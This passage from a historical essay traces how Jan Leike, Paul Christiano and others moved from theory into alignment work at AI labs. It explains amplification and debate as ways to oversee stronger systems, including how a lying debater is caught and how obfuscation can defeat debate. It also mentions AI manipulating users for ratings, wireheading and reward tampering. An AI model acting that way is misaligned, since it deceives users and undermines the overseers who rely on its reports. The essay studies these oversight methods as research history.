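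This work connects Leike to alignment research before he trained a neural network for any paper. Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015, so Leike was building on Christiano's theoretical work at least a year before the two co-authored the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences.

### From software verification to DeepMind

Leike studied mathematics and computer science at Freiburg in Germany and worked on software verification, or proving that programs behave as they should. He told the Future of Life Institute that he became interested in artificial general intelligence (AGI) and its safety around 2012, during his master's degree, when he was deciding on a career and reading a lot online, and that he then came across AIXI. Nobody knew then which approach would lead to AGI, so he wanted to work on something "more timeless", and he went to the Australian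 National University in Canberra to study under Hutter.

Leike gave this account in 2019, after some years in a safety team, when he had good reason to remember an early interest in safety. His thesis is better evidence, because he finished it in November 2016, when the labs were still assembling those teams. He wrote there that creating AI more capable than people would be the biggest event in human history, and warned that people might then have as little say in events as chimpanzees have now. He wrote of aligning such systems with human values that "we have no idea how to solve these problems even in theory". He stated that the thesis was not meant to make AI more capable. He justified its abstractness by arguing that if AI threatens human existence, researchers need a formal theory to work out defences, and should assume as little as possible about how people will build AI.

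In the acknowledgements, Leike thanked MIRI for enabling him to run research workshops in its MIRIx programme, and thanked MIRI, FHI and DeepMind, among others, for paying for travel. He also thanked four fellow students for encouraging him to read more of LessWrong and of *Slate Star Codex*, a blog with many of the same readers. The alignment community had therefore given him money, collaborators and things to read before DeepMind employed him, as the recruitment explanation predicts.

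Leike's first speciality complicates that explanation. He had worked on termination analysis, which tries to prove that a program will eventually stop. This is a branch of verification, the reliability discipline from which Kohli's team at DeepMind borrowed its methods. During his doctorate he continued this work with Matthias Heizmann of Freiburg, and in 2015 and 2016 he co-authored two competition entries for a verification tool called Ultimate Automizer. A lab that wanted people who could prove things about software had reason to hire him even if nobody there had heard of superintelligence, so judging by his record alone, he could be taken for an example of convergence.

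The order of events counts against that interpretation. Leike made verification a sideline after he began reading about AGI, and he wrote his thesis on AIXI. His first published work at DeepMind was about teaching agents what people want, and he did not join Kohli in proving properties of networks. Leike credited his reading, but verification may still have prepared him for the alignment problem, since it also begins with specifying what people want, the step that went wrong in the boat race.

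Between Canberra and DeepMind he spent about six months as a postdoctoral researcher at FHI. He told Wiblin and Harris that he had gone there to concentrate on theory and had since changed his mind. In 2019 he said that AlphaGo and the Atari paper in *Nature* had convinced him that deep reinforcement learning was "going somewhere". The Atari paper came out well before he chose FHI to work on theory, so it cannot have converted him on its own. He had been thinking about AGI safety for about four years by the time deep learning changed his methods.

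Leike gave several reasons for the change. Experiments were a neglected part of safety research and seemed easier to him than theory, although he still wanted other people to pursue theory. Researchers could also make gradual progress using existing agents. Finally, he wanted to belong to the project that builds AGI and have influence while it happens, because he did not think safety could be added later or that theoretical work from outside would be enough. Any theorist impressed by AlphaGo might have given the earlier reasons, but only someone who expected AGI and worried about how it would turn out would choose an employer for the last one. Leike gave this account three years after the move, but it agrees with what he wrote in 2016.

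Leike's publications change subject abruptly. ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, lists ten of his from between 2014 and 2017 on universal AI and the theory of prediction behind it. The paper on human preferences followed in December 2017, and AIXI no longer appears in his titles after that.

### Why the theory did not carry over

Leike already knew deep reinforcement learning well. His thesis discusses at length the deep Q-network (DQN), DeepMind's Atari system, which reached 75 per cent of a human tester's performance on 29 of 49 games. Leike admitted that neural networks easily outperformed the practical approximations to AIXI. He recommended treating AIXI as an abstract description of what an intelligent agent does, not as a plan for building one.

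He could not apply his theorems directly to the networks. An AIXI-style agent models each possible environment separately, so evidence about one doesn't change the predictions of the others. A neural network uses the same adjustable numbers for every situation, so correcting its estimate for one changes its estimates for others. That alone can make learning fail, as a standard textbook example with two situations and a linear formula shows.

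Let a program estimate the value of one situation as *w* and that of a second as 2*w*, where *w* is a single adjustable number. The first situation always leads to the second, and neither ever brings a reward, so both true values are zero. Setting *w* to zero would make both estimates exact. Suppose *w* starts at 1.

The usual method of learning compares the current estimate with a target, which is the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next situation, reduced by a discount because it lies in the future. With a discount of 0.9 the target for the first situation is 0 + 0.9 × 2*w* = 1.8*w*. The current estimate is *w*, so it looks too low by 0.8*w*. With a step size of 0.1 the program corrects a tenth of the apparent error:

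$$w_{\text{new}}=w+0.1\,(0+0.9\times 2w-w)=1.08\,w$$

The correction also raises the estimate for the second situation, which is 2*w*, so the target moves further away. If the program updates only at the first situation, *w* grows by a factor of 1.08 each time. After 100 updates it is about 2,200 times its starting value, even though there is no reward. In a table with separate entries of 1 and 2, the first entry would instead rise towards 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and stop there. That value is still wrong, but visits to the second situation would correct it.

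The failure depends on where the program makes its updates. If the second situation ends the game and the program updates there just as often, its target there is zero and each update there multiplies *w* by 0.6. A pair of updates, one in each situation, then multiplies *w* by 1.08 × 0.6, or about 0.65, so the estimates shrink to zero as they should. A program that learns only about its own current behaviour meets situations as often as that behaviour leads to them, and mathematicians have proved that linear formulas converge for several such methods. Q-learning, the basis of DQN, learns about the best behaviour while the program follows some other behaviour, and it has no such guarantee in general. Leike wrote in 2016 that nobody had a guarantee of convergence for any method using networks.

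DQN's designers had made training work by retraining the network on random samples of its past experience and calculating targets from an older copy of the network. The older copy would not fix the two-situation example, because each time the program refreshed the copy, *w* would again climb towards 1.8 times the copy's value. Yet DQN learned to play dozens of games. Theorists could show that such methods might fail but could not explain why they so often succeeded. The bounds that Leike wanted, such as how much data a network of a given size needs, did not exist. He saw a choice between developing the missing theory, which "many smart people have tried for a long time", and changing tools.

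A few of his questions did carry over. In the thesis he listed what DQN lacked as a model for more capable AI. It had no memory for things it could not currently see. It explored by occasionally acting at random, so it scored nothing in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player has to get past several obstacles before the first reward. Leike's work on Thompson sampling suggested that an agent should instead commit to an exploratory plan for long enough to see its results. DQN also had no reason to be careful, because a lost game starts again, whereas a robot that drives off a cliff cannot learn from the mistake. A more capable successor might also tamper with its own reward mechanism, which researchers call wireheading.

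Leike observed that the algorithms of 2016 were not clever enough to understand their own workings, let alone tamper with them, so no company had to solve wireheading to sell a product. At DeepMind he then used methods from mainstream deep learning to work on a problem from alignment research, where an agent's reward should come from, which Hutter's formula had left open. He later called it a mistake to have become absorbed in technical details that matter for publishing papers on AIXI but do little to help people understand real systems.

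### Legg, Orseau, Everitt, Aslanides and Filan

Shane Legg preceded all of them. He completed his doctorate under Hutter in 2008 with a thesis called *Machine Super Intelligence*, which discusses near its end whether such machines would be dangerous, and he co-founded DeepMind two years later. Because he helped create the lab, nobody on the alignment side could have placed him there, so he does not count as a theorist entrant for the recruitment explanation. He had, however, considered the existential-risk argument before DeepMind had any deep learning results to attract people. He also took part in the later research, and ML Anthology has five papers he wrote with Leike and others between 2017 and 2021.

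Legg's background also makes AIXI seem closer to DeepMind's work on Atari games. Leike noted in his thesis that a large and varied set of video games is arguably a "wide range of environments", the phrase in Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, and that the game score provides the goal. A student of universal AI who joined DeepMind could see its programme as an attempt to build what Hutter had defined. Deep learning would have appealed more to such a student than to most mathematicians, for reasons unrelated to worry about AI risk.

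Laurent Orseau, a collaborator of Hutter's group, proved in 2010 that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, and he designed agents that seek knowledge instead of reward. Of the people discussed here, only Legg has an earlier record on safety problems. By 2011, a year before Leike's interest began, Orseau and Mark Ring had published on agents that modify themselves and agents that deceive their own reward mechanism. In 2016 he and Stuart Armstrong of FHI wrote about agents that people can safely interrupt. These papers show that he took the problems seriously as mathematics, but they are weaker evidence of worry than Leike's plain statement in his thesis. Orseau's joint papers with Leike show no sign of a similar change of method. One of them, from 2020, is about the pitfalls of learning a reward function, so he followed Leike to the new subject at least once.

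Tom Everitt overlapped with Leike in Canberra, and in 2015 they wrote a paper with Hutter on decision-making by agents that are part of the world they act on. Leike's theorems were mostly about optimality, and he discussed the danger only in his concluding chapter, whereas Everitt made safety the subject of his theoretical work before he joined DeepMind's safety researchers. In 2016 Everitt published one paper with Hutter on how to avoid wireheading, and another with Daniel Filan, Mayank Daswani and Hutter on whether a rational agent would rewrite its own goals. He also had less need to change methods than Leike did. By 2019 one of the three groups in DeepMind's technical AGI safety team was modelling what incentives agents would have in different situations, work close to what Everitt had studied in Canberra.

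There is less evidence about Filan and John Aslanides. Filan wrote an undergraduate thesis, supervised by Hutter and Leike, on a prior that penalises slow programs as well as long ones. He was one of the four students who encouraged Leike's reading of LessWrong, so he probably knew the existential-risk argument early. In 2017 Aslanides wrote a survey of universal reinforcement learning with Leike and Hutter that included experiments, a step from proofs towards working code. Their papers with Leike stop in 2016 and 2017, and co-authorship does not show whether either man later learned deep learning, or why.

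Legg, Leike and Everitt were all supervised by Hutter, which makes their careers harder to interpret. Scientists often hire people whose training they know, so DeepMind might have hired Hutter's students for that reason alone, whatever the students thought about existential risk. Christiano and others who came from mathematics and theoretical computer science had no such connection, so their moves are better evidence of whether worry about existential risk brought theorists into the labs.

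## Mathematicians, theoretical computer scientists and economists who learned machine learning

Paul Christiano wrote about the dangers of advanced AI for almost six years before he published anything on deep learning. He earned a degree in mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a doctorate in computer science at Berkeley, according to *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024), a profile from NIST, the US standards agency where he later held a post.

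### From LessWrong to OpenAI

Christiano told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he "started thinking about this stuff in 2010 or so", and a LessWrong post from that year supports the date. He posted *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* on 20 December 2010 (paulfchristiano, 2010). "Unfriendly AI" was the forum's term for an AI whose goals conflict with people's. Yudkowsky commented on the post.

In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (April 2012), Christiano tried to specify a goal precisely enough for a machine to pursue. "Indirect normativity" is Bostrom's name for giving a machine a procedure for working out what is good, instead of a list of good things. Christiano claimed that, to his knowledge, this was the first precise goal that would not obviously end terribly if a machine pursued it without restriction, but he did not think he had solved the problem of controlling AI. The post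 came before the photograph classifier of late 2012 that started the rush into neural networks, so deep learning's success cannot have caused his interest.

His academic work was on other subjects. His paper *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (2014) asks how honest people can use one another's reports when some of the reports are lies. In one version, people repeatedly decide whether to try something and then announce how it went. Each trial brings a gain or loss of at most ρ. With *N* participants and *T* trials, Christiano proved that the honest ones together fall short of a benchmark for the best they could have done by no more than a constant times

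$$\rho\sqrt[3]{NT^2}$$

Dividing by *T* gives the shortfall per trial, which is at most a constant times ρ multiplied by the cube root of *N*/*T*. That cube root is a half after eight trials per participant and a tenth after a thousand. The liars' influence on the average result therefore shrinks as the number of trials per participant grows, whatever they do. The paper is not about AI, but people would want the same kind of guarantee from a machine whose motives they could not check.

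In *AMA*, a 2021 online question-and-answer session, Christiano recalled that he trained mostly as a theorist as an undergraduate, learned about machine learning when he started graduate school and then decided to do applied work at OpenAI. He spent three to six months studying machine learning alone, which he said was useful "despite being a bit of a digression". He also used the final projects of some graduate classes to practise on open problems with a teacher's guidance. His calling the study a digression suggests that he did not move because deep learning was the most exciting subject available.

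By June 2016 he was an intern at OpenAI, according to MIRI's monthly newsletter (MIRI, 2016). The Future of Humanity Institute listed the posts he was writing at the time, including *The Reward Engineering Problem*. In *Team update*, Greg Brockman introduced him to OpenAI's readers as a Berkeley doctoral student who "has written extensively about AI safety" and had won best paper and best student paper awards at STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing. He became a full-time employee in January 2017, according to OpenAI's second *Team update*, and completed his doctorate the same year.

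Christiano's first deep learning paper came out in October 2016 and had nothing to do with alignment. *Transfer from Simulation to Real World through Learning Deep Inverse Dynamics Model* (Christiano, Shah et al., 2016) is about robots that learn in a simulator and then have to act in the real world, where friction and weight are never quite the same. Suppose a certain push bends a robot's elbow to 30 degrees in the simulator, but only to 25 on the real robot because its joint is stiffer. The method takes 30 degrees as the target and uses a neural network, trained on the real robot's movements, to compute the push needed to reach it.

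Christiano told TIME that his "natural comparative advantage" was in theory, but that he did experiments because empirical work on alignment was undeveloped, and at OpenAI he could help it get started and build some basic things that ought to exist. Answering readers' questions in 2021, he said he had spent so long at OpenAI largely because he wanted to get a serious effort going to align the best current models. These are late recollections, like Leike's, but they agree with the posts of 2010 and 2012 and Brockman's introduction, which all date from the time.

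His forecasts suggest the same thing, although he gave them from memory. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that in 2011 he had expected no "insane AI" for ten years, and then a chance that levelled off at about 1 per cent a year. In 2016 he expected none for five years, and then a chance of 1 or 2 per cent a year. Both forecasts put the earliest date at about 2021. His estimate for the years after that rose a little between 2011 and 2016, a period that included the Atari results and AlphaGo. Leike, by contrast, said those two results convinced him.

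### A weak judge and a stronger system

Christiano's best-known theoretical work is about how people could supervise a system more capable than they are. In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, the former student in Hutter's group, he said that machines may come to do nearly all important intellectual work, as if every person had ten bad employees. He compared the likely result to being a very rich person who gives instructions and finds that nothing really happens, but can never find out whom to hold responsible.

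The same difficulty arises in training. A network needs a signal of how well it has done. A computer can supply one for a game of Go, and a person can supply one for labelling photographs. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) considers tasks "beyond human scale", such as designing a transit system or managing the security of a large computer network, where no single person can judge the work. Waiting to see the results takes years. Training on a convenient substitute, such as users' reported satisfaction, is dangerous because the system may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

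Their answer is to break the hard question into parts that a person can judge. One of their puzzles can be pictured as a row of 64 lockers, each holding a slip of paper with a locker number on it. No number appears twice. The task is to work out where someone ends up after starting at locker 3 and following the slips for eight steps. If the route is 3, 17, 42, 5, 60, 21, 8, 33, 50, the right answer is 50. The judge has time to open at most one locker.

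With assistants, the judge can work out where eight steps from locker 3 lead. The judge asks one assistant where the first four steps lead, and the assistant answers 60. Another assistant reports that four steps from locker 60 lead to 50, so the judge answers 50. Each assistant can split its question in the same way, into two questions of two steps and then into questions of one step, which anyone can answer by opening one locker.

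So far this saves the judge's time but not the assistants', since between them they still open eight lockers. Training removes most of that work. A neural network first learns to copy the judge's answers to one-step questions. The judge can then answer a two-step question by putting two one-step questions to copies of the network, and the network learns to give the two-step answer directly. Now two of those make a four-step answer. Six doublings are enough for 64 steps, the longest route in the experiments. The judge and the copies together are always somewhat more capable than the network alone, so the network always has something to learn from, and nobody ever has to supply an answer key. Christiano and his co-authors called this iterated amplification. (Their actual training ran continuously, without separate rounds.)

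The scheme depends on reliable look-ups. If each look-up were wrong one time in a hundred and nobody caught the mistakes, a route of 64 steps would avoid error with probability 0.99<sup>64</sup>, or about 0.53, so nearly half the long answers would be unreliable. The judge's way of splitting questions also has to be sound, because nothing else in the system defines a good answer.

A related proposal, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), replaces the judge's assistants with two AI systems that argue against each other, and a person decides who won. Suppose one system, Alice, falsely claims that eight steps from locker 3 lead to 51. The judge makes her say where she is after four steps, and she truthfully says 60. Her opponent, Bob, then attacks the second half of her route, from 60 to 51. She gives 8 as its midpoint, and Bob attacks the stretch from 8 to 51. She gives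 33 as the midpoint of that stretch, which leaves only her claim that locker 33 contains the number 51. The judge opens it and finds 50, so Alice loses.

Lying about a midpoint would not have helped her, because if the whole claim is false, at least one of its halves is false, and Bob can always pick that half. If she had told the truth from the start, he would have had no false claim to challenge. The judge opened one locker after three challenges. A route of a million steps would need only about twenty, because each challenge halves the remaining route.

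Irving, Christiano and Amodei expressed this in terms of complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time or memory they require. They modelled the human judge as a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Working alone, such a judge can answer questions in the class P. If someone else proposes an answer with supporting evidence and the judge only checks it, the judge can handle questions in the class NP. For example, a judge can quickly check that a timetable has no clashes, even though finding such a timetable may take a very long search.

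The same judge can decide every problem in PSPACE if two debaters take a polynomial number of turns. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and it includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. Computer scientists believe PSPACE is far larger than P, although nobody has proved it. The theorem gave its authors hope that people could keep control of AI without settling for weaker models.

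But the theorem makes the strong assumption that the debaters are perfect and the judge never gets the final check wrong. People are not polynomial-time programs, and many of the questions they care about do not come down to a fact as plain as the number in a locker. Bob also has to know which half of Alice's argument is false. In a long, tangled argument he might know there is an error but be unable to find it, a difficulty that researchers call obfuscation. Theorists are still working on debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) cites a progress report that Christiano co-wrote in 2020 and papers from 2023 and 2025, the last of them on avoiding obfuscation.

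Christiano's training gave him this way of posing the problem. Theorists had long studied weak verifiers that question powerful, untrusted provers. When a reader asked for his favourite mathematical object, he chose a probabilistically checkable proof, which is written so that a verifier reading only a few randomly chosen symbols will probably detect if it is false. He thought learning theory was the part of theoretical computer science most relevant to alignment, and recommended cryptography and online algorithms as practice in making intuitive problems precise.

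### Trying the idea on neural networks

For the 2018 paper on amplification, Christiano and colleagues trained a Transformer, the kind of network that later became standard for language models, on the locker puzzle and four other tasks. One was finding the shortest route between two points in a graph of 64 points. They compared the results with ordinary training, in which the network sees the correct answers. With amplification, the Transformer learned all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown, and training took about twice as much computation per question.

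Amplification used tens of thousands of examples of how the expert split a question and combined the replies, whereas ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers. A second network learned to imitate the expert's splitting, so the researchers did not have to consult the expert each time. They expected amplification to need less from the expert on realistic tasks too, because splitting a question with help is never harder than answering it without help.

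In these experiments, however, the expert was a short program, and the researchers acknowledged that they had learned nothing about whether people can break up real questions. Ought, a non-profit with Christiano on its board, studied that question under the name "factored cognition". *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes factored cognition, debate and amplification as closely related, since each reduces a large question to pieces that a person can handle.

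Amplification resembles AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo. AlphaZero searches ahead to find better moves than its network would choose, trains the network to imitate those moves, and then searches again with the improved network. Christiano and his co-authors adapted this mainstream deep learning technique by replacing the search with a person and several copies of the network. Game results show whether AlphaZero is improving, but amplification has no score outside the judge's own decisions, as would be true in the cases that worried the researchers.

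This also helps explain why Christiano could keep using his theory in a lab when Leike could not keep using his. Leike's theorems described the agent, whereas Christiano's described the supervisor and the structure of the questions. Christiano's theorems require that a network can learn to predict the answers, but don't depend on how it does so. The trained network may learn a different method from the judge's steps, which Christiano and colleagues counted as an advantage because solving the parts separately is often inefficient. The drawback is that a judge who understands every step of the training still does not know how the finished network reaches its answers.

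Christiano thought research in machine learning and in theory takes much the same skills, although machine learning involves more switching between tasks and theory involves following one line of thought for a long time. Experiments had taught him to start with simple cases he could debug and to isolate his assumptions. They had also given him a better idea of which assumptions are reasonable when he proves things about machine learning. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that most theoretical computer science has very little chance of affecting practice, and that this is clear in advance because the easy theoretical problems are seldom the ones that matter to people who build things. A theorist who wants to affect practice has to find out what the real constraints are and choose a problem that bears on them. Christiano's worry about AI had determined what he wanted to affect before he knew any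 machine learning.

In 2018 a company could have sold almost any AI product without knowing how to supervise systems that no person could judge, so by the standard Christiano later gave Wiblin, his choice of this problem counts in favour of recruitment. The origin of the method also favours recruitment, because he worked it out in posts on alignment before he tried it on a network. However, the trials had so far succeeded only on small puzzles, with a program in place of the human judge.

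### Theorists with no recorded worry

OpenAI also hired theorists who had left no record of worrying about AI. One was Jakub Pachocki, who had just finished a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon on the theory of optimisation. He had helped to invent the fastest known methods for solving certain systems of equations and for finding the point with the smallest total distance to a given set of points. OpenAI announced his hiring in its second *Team update*, which also lists Christiano among the interns joining full-time. Christiano, who arrived within a year of him, had a similar background and had won prizes for his own work on optimisation.

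Several others came from mathematics, science and programming competitions. Brockman introduced Marcin Andrychowicz, who had won three gold medals at the International Olympiad in Informatics and had worked in deep learning for a year, and Prafulla Dhariwal, an MIT undergraduate with gold medals in mathematics, physics and astronomy. Rafał Józefowicz had moved from competitive programming and finance into deep learning a year and a half earlier, and already had the best language model of the time to his credit. Brockman mentioned safety only in connection with Christiano.

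Brockman's welcomes of a sentence or two are poor evidence of what these people believed. Some may have been worried about AI without his mentioning it, though he did mention it for one of them. The lists also show that OpenAI was willing to take on strong mathematicians and programmers with only a year or so of deep learning experience, so hiring a theorist was less surprising than the recruitment explanation requires. Christiano might well have got his internship because of his prizes and a few months' study, even if he had never posted on LessWrong.

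The pull explanation is enough to explain the moves of Pachocki, Andrychowicz, Dhariwal and Józefowicz. It can also explain how Christiano was able to get into a lab, but not why he had been writing about alignment since 2010, why he regarded machine learning as a digression, or why he spent four years on experiments although he thought he was better at theory, and returned to it in 2021. The recruitment explanation does better on those points, and Christiano is its clearest case outside Hutter's group. Daniel Ziegler, whom 80,000 Hours interviewed about his move to OpenAI, is a weaker test because he came from a doctorate in machine learning.

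Jacob Hilton's case fits both explanations equally well. When he began studying reinforcement learning at OpenAI in 2018, the lab already had a safety team, and deep learning was attracting mathematicians of every kind. Only evidence from before 2018 that he was concerned about alignment, like Christiano's posts or the last chapter of Leike's thesis, could distinguish between the two explanations.

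Few entrants seem to have come from economics. None of the six people named most often trained as an economist. The closest background on OpenAI's two early lists is Józefowicz's time in finance, and there is no sign that he had a safety motive. Christiano did advise newcomers to learn some economics, as part of a broad, shallower knowledge of several fields, including algorithms, alongside a fairly deep knowledge of machine learning. He also recommended algorithmic game theory, which combines economists' questions about incentives with computer scientists' questions about what anyone can feasibly calculate. His own paper on reputation is close to this field, but he came to it from computer science.

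## Who recruited them and how they retrained

Christiano prepared for OpenAI by studying machine learning on his own for a few months, and Leike knew deep reinforcement learning well by the time he finished his thesis on AIXI. People who wanted to follow them in 2018 could get advice, coaching and occasionally money from the effective altruism movement. The recruitment explanation depends partly on how much of this help existed when the first theorists moved, and on whether the labs wanted the people who received it.

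Most of the public advice came from 80,000 Hours. It restarted its individual career coaching in 2017 with a special focus on AI and coached 30 people in two weeks, according to the *EA Newsletter* (2017). It interviewed Amodei on its podcast that year and Leike in March 2018. The most practical episode, *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), came out in November 2018 and featured two engineers who had left their doctorates, Daniel Ziegler of OpenAI and Catherine Olsson of Google Brain.

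### Daniel Ziegler's six weeks

Ziegler studied computer science at MIT. His undergraduate research was in formal verification, the field Leike had started in, and he helped prove that a file system (the software that keeps track of a computer's stored files) would never lose data. He said he came to AI safety through effective altruism. Near the end of his degree, he was looking for work that would make a difference and had gradually become convinced that AI might soon have a huge effect on the world.

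Stanford accepted him for a doctorate in machine learning, though he had almost no experience in the field. He went on leave after two weeks. He had a lot of catching up to do, had no research idea of his own that he thought would matter much, and had just had a false alarm about his heart from a genetic test. Although he came to OpenAI from a machine learning doctorate, he belongs with the people who retrained rather than the machine learning researchers who changed employer, because he called the programs he wrote to prepare for his job interview "very nearly my first serious project in machine learning".

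After a couple of months off, Ziegler decided to become a research engineer, someone who builds and tests the systems that research scientists propose. In January 2018 he asked Amodei, who led OpenAI's safety team, how to prepare. On Amodei's advice, he and a housemate spent about six weeks on deep reinforcement learning, according to 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), the guide Olsson wrote to accompany the podcast. Ziegler and his housemate read 20 to 30 of the roughly 50 key papers on a list compiled by Josh Achiam, a researcher on Amodei's team. They spent about an hour and a half reading each paper and half an hour discussing it. This took 40 to 60 hours in total, at most a quarter of six 40-hour weeks, and Ziegler sometimes coded for 12 hours a day, so he spent most of his time writing and debugging programs.

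They picked a handful of algorithms from the papers and programmed them themselves. Some were versions of DQN, DeepMind's Atari system, which estimates the value of each action and chooses the best. The others were policy gradient methods, which adjust the network directly to make it more likely to repeat actions that turned out well. Each algorithm took two to ten days, and they worked on several at once while experiments ran. They tested each one on easy tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, before trying harder ones, such as the Atari game *Breakout*.

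A learning program with a mistake in it may still learn a little, so it is hard to tell from disappointing results whether the code is wrong or only the settings. Besides adjusting the settings, Ziegler and his housemate reread the code and tracked measurements such as entropy, the randomness of the agent's choices. Entropy is one bit when an agent picks each of two actions half the time, and about 0.08 bits when it picks one of them 99 per cent of the time. A fall that far early in training suggests that the agent has stopped trying alternatives before finding out which is better. They worked on their version of PPO, a policy gradient method, until it performed nearly as well as OpenAI's published code, which required comparing details as small as how OpenAI's program rescaled its observations before passing them to the network.

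OpenAI and MIRI both offered Ziegler a job. He chose OpenAI because he thought its safety team had the most promising approach. He believed the team had hired him mostly for his interview, in which he had to write reinforcement learning code quickly and get it to work. He had prepared for exactly this task. The team's leader had told him what to study, and another member had given him the reading list. He also started with a strong computer science degree. 80,000 Hours interviewed him because he had succeeded, so his case shows that six weeks could be enough but not how often it was.

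### Catherine Olsson's route

Olsson had no such plan. She told Wiblin and Harris that she had always wanted to study something "at the intersection of minds and machines". She took degrees in computer science and in brain and cognitive science at MIT, then spent three years on a doctorate in computational neuroscience at New York University. She found the work solitary and slow. In the spring of 2016 she wrote to Greg Brockman of OpenAI, whom she knew slightly from MIT, asking whether he had any jobs. As a trial project, she programmed an interface for one of OpenAI's tools in her afternoons and evenings. The trial went well, and she joined as a software engineer.

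Olsson said she wanted to join the rise of deep learning "just for ordinary reasons of career prestige and high pay". But she also had many friends who worried about the long-term effects of AI, and she preferred a lab that had humanity's benefit in mind. Her first projects at OpenAI, which were not about safety, included Universe, an attempt to let agents train on any computer game. She also joined the team building agents for *Dota 2*, a game between two teams of five, where she worked on measuring progress. An agent that trains against itself is always evenly matched, so its results don't show whether it is improving. Olsson and her colleagues therefore had it play earlier and later versions of itself and tracked how often each one won.

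She concluded only after she arrived that very few people were thinking seriously about the long term, and she then began to steer her career in that direction. She does not meet the definition of a theorist entrant, because she had not trained as a theorist and joined before she was seriously worried. The pull explanation fits her better than anyone else whose motives are recorded in as much detail, but it is not a full explanation, because her friends' worries were one reason she chose OpenAI.

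At Google Brain, Olsson joined Ian Goodfellow's team, which studied adversarial examples. She thought it very unlikely that anyone would defeat a real system by slightly changing every pixel of an image. She considered this a useful toy problem for sharpening researchers' definitions, because it shows that networks do not learn the concepts people hope they will. She said there was "really not much happening at Google Brain" in AI safety if the term refers to people who use it for their own work, but that the company's work on privacy, fairness and interpretability (finding out what goes on inside a network) also counted if it means widening the range of things people can reliably get AI to do. Her own work was ordinary reliability research that she did partly for long-term reasons, as one would expect by 2018 if the convergence explanation is right.

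### The guide of November 2018

Olsson wrote her guide for software engineers. Its steps, in order, are:

1. Check that you have a technical degree or comparable experience, could pass a software engineering interview at Google, want to work on AI safety and are willing to move to London or the San Francisco Bay Area. Anyone who meets these conditions can apply at once for the jobs that need no machine learning.
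2. If you want a job that does need it, read a couple of engineers' accounts of debugging learning programs to see whether you would enjoy the work.
3. Learn the basics from a free online course in a few hours a week, or persuade your employer to let you learn them at work.
4. Write to the team you hope to join, explain what you plan to study and ask for comments.
5. Choose a branch of machine learning that the team works on, read a few dozen of its main papers and program a few of its basic algorithms. Allow at least 200 hours, and probably more.
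6. Apply, and name the area of research you want. If no safety team will take you, find a job that gives you relevant experience and move later.

Ziegler had done the fifth step ten months earlier. The 200 hours are about five working weeks. In 2019, Wiblin repeated the advice from the last step to Christiano.

Olsson thought that learners did not need to focus on safety while practising, and that well-known algorithms were probably better to practise on. Two of the four branches she suggested, defences against adversarial examples and the verification of networks, belong to reliability research. Her list of employers included Kohli's team at DeepMind as well as the technical AGI safety team, and Google, which had no team with "AI safety" in its name. A reader who followed the guide could therefore have ended up doing reliability research with colleagues who had never considered the existential-risk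 argument.

The guide is less useful to a mathematician who wants to choose research problems. Leike discussed research jobs with Wiblin and Harris in March 2018. Amodei had told listeners to test themselves by reproducing recent papers quickly, which is how Ziegler later prepared. Leike put more weight on whether someone becomes obsessed with questions that nobody can answer and can explain new ideas clearly. He said DeepMind employed research engineers to do much of the programming so that its scientists had time to think. For a research post, he recommended a doctorate in machine learning or equivalent experience. Ziegler found the two jobs more similar at OpenAI, and guessed that about three-quarters of a researcher's work there was the same as an engineer's.

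### Who paid for retraining

Wiblin and Harris suggested that listeners who could not afford to stop working might apply to Effective Altruism Grants "whenever it next opens". The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement, ran this programme. Applications had closed on 14 October 2018, 19 days before the episode came out (Centre for Effective Altruism, *EA Grants applications are now open*, 2018). The Centre expected to open another round early in 2019. Ross (2019), who had taken over the programme, acknowledged that this round never opened and apologised. She had found poor records, promises that staff had made only verbally, and at least one person who had waited about a year for the money. The programme has since closed.

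Effective Altruism Grants was meant for people like Ziegler, among others. *Announcing Effective Altruism Grants*, the Centre for Effective Altruism's launch notice of June 2017, gave the example of £10,000 over three months for somebody moving into a more useful career. The Centre's *Effective Altruism Grants project update* reports 722 applications, 63 interviews and 22 people chosen to receive a total of £369,924.

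Very little of this money paid for people to learn machine learning. Girish Sastry received £6,180 to teach himself the parts of the subject most relevant to safety, and Zac Kenton received £5,710 to begin research at the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms, a university laboratory. Together they got about 3 per cent of the total. Oliver Habryka got almost five times their combined amount to rebuild the forum LessWrong. The Centre's legal purposes also prevented it from funding master's degrees or doctorates. In 2018 it gave another 22 grants worth about $850,000, but only to people referred by trusted members of the movement. One of these grants helped a political scientist move into AI politics and strategy.

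The Centre assessed applicants as much as their projects. Its staff put particular weight on whether applicants shared the movement's values, and found that many of the best applications came from people already deeply involved in it. One assessor was himself an applicant, but the others excluded him from the discussion of his own application. This fits the recruitment explanation's account of how the alignment side behaved, but two small grants could not have filled the labs' safety teams.

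In August 2017 Christiano (2017), in *Funding for alignment research*, offered about $120,000 at $10,000 a month, enough for one person to do independent alignment research for a year, which suited someone who could already do the research. Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco foundation that counts advanced AI among the catastrophic risks it tries to reduce, paid for doctoral study but preferred students who were already in the field. In 2018 it chose seven machine learning researchers from more than 180 applicants and gave them about $1.245 million over five years. It wanted people who would make AI's long-term effects a central part of their research. Daniel Dewey, who had been one of FHI's first technical safety researchers, investigated the grant for the foundation. Open Philanthropy had also given $2.4 million to Kenton's Montreal laboratory in July 2017 for safety research, according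 to its *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017).

These two grants were meant to interest machine learning researchers in safety. Much less money was available for theorists moving from safety to machine learning. A funder might reasonably have thought it easier to persuade a trained machine learning researcher to work on safety than to teach machine learning to a mathematician already worried about safety.

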